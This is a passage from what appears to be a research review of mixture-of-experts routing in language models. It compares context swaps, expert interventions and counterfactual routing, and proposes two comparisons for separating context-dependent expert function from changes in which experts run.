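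Much of that similarity comes from the experts that the two sets share. Random sets with the same number of shared experts and the same weights scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower. Low-ranked experts also have small weights, so replacing them changes little. In *HDA-MoE* (2026), replacing any selected expert except the top-ranked one with an expert just below the cut-off left an average similarity of 0.949. *UniPool* (2026) chose the experts at random in one layer at a time in the deeper half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and on average the model's answers were almost as accurate as with the learned router. This fits the results for confident tokens, since an average over many predictions can hide a few for which the choice matters.

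Each kind of experiment answers a different question:

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context swap | The earlier text | The token and the model | Does context affect which experts run? |
| Expert intervention | One expert's weights or selection | The text | What does this expert contribute here? |
| Counterfactual routing | The set of experts that run | The text and all weights | Does it matter which experts run here? |

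Intervening on an expert in one text can't show whether it does the same work in others, so a researcher would have to repeat the intervention on the same token in several contexts. Counterfactual routing samples alternative experts instead of changing the context, so it doesn't measure the influence of context.

### Four combinations of routing and function

Routing and function (what the layer adds to the hidden state for a given token) can each stay the same or vary when the context changes.

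| Routing | Function | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The same experts run in both contexts, and their outputs are nearly the same |
| Stable | Variable | The same experts run, but their outputs differ |
| Variable | Stable | Different experts run, but the layer's outputs are nearly the same |
| Variable | Variable | Different experts run, and the layer's outputs differ |

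When both vary, the change of experts may not be what changed the output, because the hidden state changed too. To separate the two causes, let m(h, S) be the layer's output for hidden state *h* when the set of experts *S* runs. A context swap gives hidden states h₁ and h₂ and expert sets S₁ and S₂. A researcher can then force the experts from context 1 to run in context 2 and make two comparisons:

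m(h₁, S₁) with m(h₂, S₁): same experts, different contexts

m(h₂, S₁) with m(h₂, S₂): same context, different experts

A large difference in the first comparison means that the experts' work depends on the context, and one in the second means that the change of experts matters. If only the first is large, the routing changed but the experts were interchangeable for that token. The expert weights need to be handled as carefully as the set of selected experts, because a new context can change the weights even when the same experts run.

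None of the studies above makes both comparisons for one token in two contexts. Wang, Gu and colleagues come closest to making the second, but a different model's router chose their alternative experts. The neuron scores of Zhou and colleagues are relevant to the first, but they pool many tokens.

Judging whether two outputs are "nearly the same" also requires a baseline, as judging routing overlap does. Experts that run for almost every token may add a large common component to every output, which would make any two outputs look alike. Comparing the outputs for unrelated tokens in the same layer would reveal this. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so two outputs can score 1 even if one is ten times as large as the other. Measuring the effect on the model's predictions is a useful addition to comparing outputs, but a poor substitute for it. In the early layers of OLMoE, even removing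 most of a token's experts barely changes the prediction, so by this measure alone almost any change of experts there would look harmless, even if the new experts did entirely different work.
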